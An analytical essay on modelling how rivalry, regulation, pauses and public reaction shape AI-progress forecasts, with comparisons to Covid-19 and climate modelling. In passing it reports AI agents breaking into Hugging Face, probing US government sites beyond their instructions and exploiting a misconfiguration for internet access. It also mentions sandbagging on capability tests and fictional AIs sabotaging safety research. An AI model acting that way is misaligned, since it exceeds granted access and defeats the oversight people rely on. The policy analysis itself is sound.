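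Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* considers spending a good measure of what AI companies believe, but cautions that working out those beliefs requires assumptions about the companies' market power and the chances of a boom. Rivalry is a particular problem for the assumption that companies expect to break even. Suppose four companies compete for a $4 trillion market that only one of them will win. If each thinks it has a 50% chance, each can justify spending up to $2 trillion. If they all spent that much, an economist who inferred the market's value from their combined $8 trillion would get double the true figure.

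The annual totals can't separate rivalry from shared optimism, because both would make all the companies raise their budgets at about the same time. Checking whether a company raises its budget after a competitor does, when nothing else has changed, would give better evidence. Knowing whether companies build more than their own demand forecasts call for would also help, but only the companies have those forecasts. The present data most likely mean that better AI started the boom, expectations set its size, and rivalry made it larger by an unknown amount.

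Why companies invest matters less for forecasts of the next year or two, because they have already signed for much of the spending. Microsoft's commitments for leases that haven't started yet rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, and some of those leases begin as late as 2031. Contracts like these would delay the effects of a loss of confidence. A preset spending path is therefore adequate for a short forecast, but a longer one needs at least one scenario where outside funding stops. The cause of the spending matters more to anyone hoping to slow the build-up. If companies spend mainly because they fear each other, an agreement to hold back could reduce spending without anyone changing their mind about what AI is worth.

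## Governments, developers and the public that react

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecast dates assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns. The forecasters admitted that they hadn't made this clear before. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but in practice they had hardly considered them, and some forecasters had assumed there would be none.

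A conditional forecast like this one describes what would happen if a stated assumption held. An unconditional forecast of what will happen has to include the chance that governments, developers or the public change the pace.

### Three different probabilities

Suppose there's a 50% chance that AI research is easy enough for the Automated Coder to arrive by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes. Fast progress alarms people, so governments intervene 60% of the time if research is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. Any intervention delays the Automated Coder beyond 2028.

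| Question | Probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| What if nobody were to intervene? | 50% |
| What if we look only at histories where nobody did intervene? | 33% |
| What will happen, all things considered? | 20% |

The AI Futures Project publishes figures like the one in the top row, but someone deciding whether to retrain as a programmer needs the one in the bottom row. The 33% is lower than the 50% because governments mostly leave AI alone when progress is slow, though the two are easy to confuse. A forecaster who deletes the simulated histories that contain a pause will get 33% and underestimate how fast AI could go.

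### Simulating a limit on computing power

A conditional forecast is more useful to lawmakers if they can change the condition and see what happens. The AI Futures Model couldn't do this well until August, because it multiplied all the computing power a company had ever used for training by its current software efficiency. This method works badly when the supply of computing power suddenly falls. If the modeller cuts the accumulated total tenfold, capability drops immediately, even though the company still has its best AI model. If the modeller instead slows additions to the total, the formula still applies each new algorithm's efficiency gains to all past training, so the cut has little effect.

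The newer version simulates the training run itself, so a better algorithm helps only with later training:

effective compute gained per year = training compute per year × S

In a simulation of this kind, a company that loses 90% of its computing power for research and training takes about six times as long to get through takeoff, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because software partly makes up for the missing chips. Call the slowdown N. With a tenth of the computing power, research effort falls by a factor of 10^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly research depends on computing power. But the company also reaches each level of capability later, with software that is 10/N times as efficient as it would otherwise have had at that level. Better software makes the next improvement harder to find, by a factor of (10/N)^β. Putting these together gives:

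N = 10^ζ × (10/N)^β, so N = 10^((ζ+β)/(1+β))

With ζ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, for example, N is 6.

The same formula can roughly estimate what a real rule might do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they must publish. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable. The proposal assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% would, for an effective total of 10%. If a company had been using 60% of its computing power to improve its AI, the rule would cut that sixfold and make progress about four times slower.

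Stopping growth in computing power can also have a large effect. In an earlier run of the model with Kokotajlo's parameters, freezing computing power at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039, though the result was very sensitive to the date of the freeze. Whitfill and colleagues would predict an even more persistent delay, since progress in their model eventually dwindles to nothing if computing power stops growing.

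### Making policy respond

In all these simulations, the modeller still decides when the limit begins, so policy is an exogenous input. To make it endogenous, the model has to calculate how likely a limit is.

In the simplest case, suppose there is a fixed 1% chance each month that a government imposes a binding pause on training more capable AIs. About 70% of simulated histories (0.99^36) then reach three years without a pause. Now suppose that the chance starts at 1% and rises smoothly, doubling each year, because more capable AI worries more people.

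| Time elapsed | Histories without a pause, constant 1% chance | Histories without a pause, chance doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | 84% |
| 2 years | 79% | 60% |
| 3 years | 70% | 30% |

The two assumptions produce similar forecasts in the first year, but by the third year a pause is likely under one and unlikely under the other.

The chance of a pause still rises with the calendar here, whereas in a fuller model it would depend on capability. Suppose the research loop doubles the pace of progress, so the monthly chance of a pause doubles every six months instead of every year. Fewer than 1% of histories now reach three years without a pause. But AI needs only 18 months to become as capable as it would have been after three years, and about 55% of histories get that far without a pause, compared with 30% at the slower pace. Faster progress therefore makes a pause more likely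 by any given date but less likely before AI reaches any given level of capability. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone concerned about dangerous capabilities.

A model can also overstate the effect of a pause by treating a 12-month pause as a 12-month delay. If secret or exempt research continues at a fifth of the normal speed, AI ends the pause 9.6 months behind where it would have been. If developers then go twice as fast as normal until they have recovered half the loss, the lasting delay is only 4.8 months.

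Which countries a pause covers matters most when the pause is long. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. On that estimate, a two-year pause in the United States alone would hold back the world's best AI for about one year, and progress would then continue at China's pace. A pause that both countries observed could last much longer.

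Companies could get around most rules. If they had to use all their chips to serve customers, they could prepare training data beforehand or pay an outside firm to generate it. If the limit depended on test scores, they could train their AIs to do badly on the tests. The proposal would counter evasion with auditors who have the same access as employees, harsh penalties, and protection for whistleblowers. Any estimate of how well this would work is a guess, so the model should treat evasion as an uncertain parameter rather than a fixed discount.

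The catch-up period after a pause is just as uncertain. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines "overhangs", meaning resources or improvements that developers could exploit quickly once the pause ends. The most important is undiscovered software efficiency, because it is large and developers can use it up fast. Reducing one overhang tends to increase another. For example, if a pause slows algorithmic progress while chip factories keep running, AI reaches the takeoff threshold with more chips and more easy software improvements left. The pause then delays takeoff but makes it faster.

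Some proposed rules would automatically become stricter as AI progress speeds up. One of the AI Futures Project's options would let companies use AIs for AI research only if the AIs finished training at least nine months earlier. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old AI is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule has little effect. During a very fast takeoff, a nine-month-old AI would be far behind the newest ones, so the rule would slow research much more. Modelers can include a rule like this as a balancing loop without guessing when politicians will act.

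### What governments and companies did in 2026

The events of 2026 are the first real evidence of how people respond to very capable AI. Few of those responses changed the pace of AI progress.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses | Over | Short delays at one company |
| OpenAI's new security and monitoring rules | In use | A continuing cost at one company |
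| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | Probably small |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Request to the US government | None |
| Amodei's legislation | Proposal | None |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Filed | None yet |
| EU delay to rules for high-risk AI | In force | Little effect on the most capable models |
| EU computing centres | Planned | None yet |

OpenAI reacted within days of an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced this on 18 August.

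Tests of an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra were another trigger besides the accident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had run these tests and couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability, at which point its own safety policy required it to slow development. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. A modeller can write down a policy of this kind as a rule: if capability passes a threshold, development slows until safeguards are ready.

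The second pause came in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it followed the disclosure of several incidents in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI later also described a research model that had exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

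The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's research. The safeguards may delay progress more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If monitoring raised the cost of all research and training by 20%, progress would be about 13% slower under the formula above (with the same ζ and β), a loss of about seven weeks over a year. The true loss is smaller because much of the company's computing isn't monitored inference, but a forecast that counted only the pauses would omit it.

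One company's pause doesn't stop its rivals. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. But OpenAI expects to pause again. A developer that stopped everything for two weeks each quarter would lose about 15% of its time. Such pauses would slow explosive growth but not prevent it, unless they became longer or more frequent as AI improved.

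Governments had done much less by December. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability and backed four California bills.

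In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, plus a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would matter most in a fast takeoff. If a new generation takes six months, adding two or three months slows progress by a quarter to a third. If AI has cut that to one month, the same wait slows progress by two-thirds or more. These figures are upper limits, since a company could do some of the work with older models while it waited.

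According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. Condon reported that in September Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

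The AI laws that American states have passed mostly concern information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the requirements in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These could still affect the pace of AI development indirectly, because people can react only to accidents they hear about. California also sued OpenAI in November, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A large penalty would give every developer a reason to be slower and more careful, but courts usually take years to impose one.

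Other responses went the opposite way. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Those duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay probably makes AI easier to sell in Europe but has little effect on the most capable models. The EU also plans to build seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in November. That is less than 5% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

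*AI 2027* included both kinds of response. In one ending, a committee of officials and company leaders votes to slow down after signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, as Eli Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In reality, a company paused by itself, about a year earlier than in the story. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this in August. Their largest error concerned public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no rise, though they wondered whether it was a poor measure.

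This evidence is not enough to estimate the monthly chance of a binding pause. No government imposed one in the five months after the Hugging Face attack, but even with a 10% monthly chance, five months without a pause would be more likely than not. The record is more useful for choosing the form of the model. Accidents and test results set off the responses, so the modelled chance of a pause should jump after such an event instead of rising smoothly. The model should also have developers react much sooner than legislatures.

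### Epidemics

Epidemiologists have more experience with this problem, because people avoid each other when a disease gets worse. In March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour, which they called unlikely. Britain announced a lockdown a week later. Because governments and the public did react, the much lower early death toll doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

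Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz (2019), in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, compared a standard epidemic model with one in which people reduce their contacts as cases rise. The two outbreaks grew at almost the same speed at first, but the one with behaviour change ended with far fewer cases. The researchers then used both models to forecast a simulated outbreak in which people did change their behaviour, updating each model as new data arrived. The updates corrected the early errors of the model with behaviour change, but the standard model kept making poor predictions because it could not represent that change.

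A simple formula shows what caution does to the curve. Weitz and colleagues (2020) made transmission depend on recent deaths:

transmission = normal transmission ÷ (1 + (D/D₀)^k)

D is the number of deaths per day, D₀ is the number at which transmission halves, and k measures how sharply people react. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and k is 2. Deaths stop rising when each infected person infects only one other, which happens when D is about 1.2 times D₀. If the disease were twice as contagious, deaths would level off at 2 times D₀. The epidemic has a long plateau instead of one high peak, and the height of the plateau depends as much on people's tolerance for deaths as on the virus.

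These results come from simulations, but Covid-19 also allowed a test on real forecasts. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) examined predictions of US deaths that many modelling teams had sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Models that projected how people would react tended to make better long-range predictions. This may be partly because better teams were more likely to include behaviour. But the researchers also built a very simple model in which the perceived risk of death continually changed transmission. Its predictions were useful up to 20 weeks ahead and about as accurate as those of the best submitted models. The researchers designed it after seeing which features had worked, so the test was easier than a live forecast.

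More detail about behaviour doesn't always improve a model. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) compared three models of the first Covid-19 wave that included behaviour change, and none was best in all nine places studied. A model that calculated people's caution from the state of the epidemic often did as well as or better than one that used real data on their movements.

AI forecasters have much less evidence of how people respond than Covid-19 modellers had. Covid-19 came in several waves, so modellers could see people become careful, relax and become careful again. The responses to AI so far span a few months, mostly at one company.

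### Climate

Climate projections have usually taken future emissions as given. Beckage and colleagues (2018) connected a climate model to a model of how people respond to extreme weather. The climate model alone projected 4.9°C of warming by 2100. When they included people's responses, the projection ranged from 3.4°C to 6.2°C depending on the assumptions about behaviour, an uncertainty that the single figure had left out.

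*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore and colleagues, 2022) also included politics and technology. In its model, people's opinions depend on the weather they experience and on what people around them think. Public support leads to stronger climate policy, at a speed that depends on political institutions. Policy cuts emissions and increases the use of clean technology, which makes the technology cheaper and further policy easier. A new law can also change opinion by signalling what society approves of.

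Moore and colleagues used past observations to narrow the range of parameters, then simulated 100,000 futures. These fell into five groups, with average warming in 2100 between 1.8°C and 3.6°C above the level of 1880–1910. Almost half the runs were in a group that reached about 2.3°C. The differences depended largely on how people perceived climate change, how cheap and effective clean technology became, and how readily political institutions responded. The model also had tipping points, where a small increase in public support led to much stronger policy.

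No one yet knows whether these added loops improve forecasts. Fitting past data is a weak test of a model with so many adjustable parts, and the main results are about the year 2100, so they can't be checked yet.

Older climate forecasts show how to judge a conditional forecast fairly. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. James Hansen's 1988 model, for example, represented the physics better than its projection suggested. The projection was too warm largely because he overestimated future levels of methane and of CFCs, which governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol.

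AI forecasters could publish their assumptions about chips, spending and restrictions for each year. If the Automated Coder then arrives later than forecast, others can work out whether the model was wrong or somebody slowed development.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

People can also react to the forecast itself. For example, a minister who reads that AI will soon be dangerous may do something about it. Correct public predictions can still be possible despite such reactions, although some social scientists used to think otherwise. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that if a forecaster could predict an event correctly in private, and knows how people will react to a published prediction, then a correct public prediction also exists, as long as the reaction is continuous and the outcome stays within limits. Herbert Simon proved a similar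 result for election forecasts in the same year.

Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious AI accident next year if nobody publishes a forecast. Regulators become more careful when they read a higher number, so that:

actual chance = 40% − half the published chance

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 40% chance of a harmful event, and the forecast prompts enough caution to cut the chance to 20%. She then looks alarmist. If she had published 27%, the chance would have fallen to about 27% and she would have been right. To find that number, she has to know how regulators will respond, which is usually the hardest part.

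The theorem fails if the reaction is abrupt. Suppose the chance is 40% if regulators do nothing, but they impose a ban that cuts it to 5% whenever the published forecast is 30% or higher. No published forecast can then be correct, because the chance stays at 40% after any forecast below 30% and falls to 5% after any other. Real policies often use thresholds like this, including OpenAI's safety policy and Anthropic's draft bill.

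Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in machine learning and called it performative prediction. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. The researchers call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own predictions produce. Retraining whenever the data change is a common way to look for such a model, and they proved that it works if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex.

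In the accident example, a forecaster who keeps updating her forecast to match the latest actual chance publishes 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and so on, approaching 27%. If each published point lowered the chance by 1.5 points instead of half a point, the correct forecast would be 16%, but her forecasts would alternate between 40% and zero and never reach it.

A stable forecast doesn't necessarily have the smallest error, and neither stability nor a small error guarantees a good outcome for the world. With the abrupt reaction, publishing 30% causes the ban and gives an average squared error of 0.11, while publishing 29% causes no ban and gives an error of 0.25. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would publish 30%, whatever she thought of the ban.

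The documented effects of AI forecasts on decisions are modest. Lifland had thought *AI 2027* had a one-in-ten chance of getting about as much attention as it did, and he told AXRP that people were entering AI safety because of it. JD Vance, the US vice president, told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. The AI Futures Project lists testimony that Kokotajlo gave to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. This shows that lawmakers have heard the forecast, but not that any of them changed a vote or a budget because of it.

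The effect is clearer among the forecasters themselves. They all favour aggressive pacing once AI is roughly at the level of an Automated Coder, but disagree about whether to start now, partly because they expect that milestone at different times. Astra is the best example at a company. OpenAI slowed development because it couldn't rule out that the model had a dangerous ability. It based that decision on a model already in testing rather than a forecast years ahead.

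Even the direction of the reaction is uncertain. A forecast with an early date may lead a government to restrict AI, which would make the forecast wrong, or to race, which would help it come true. Trump's reason for not slowing AI development was that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. A government that thinks this way could take a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 as a reason to build it sooner.
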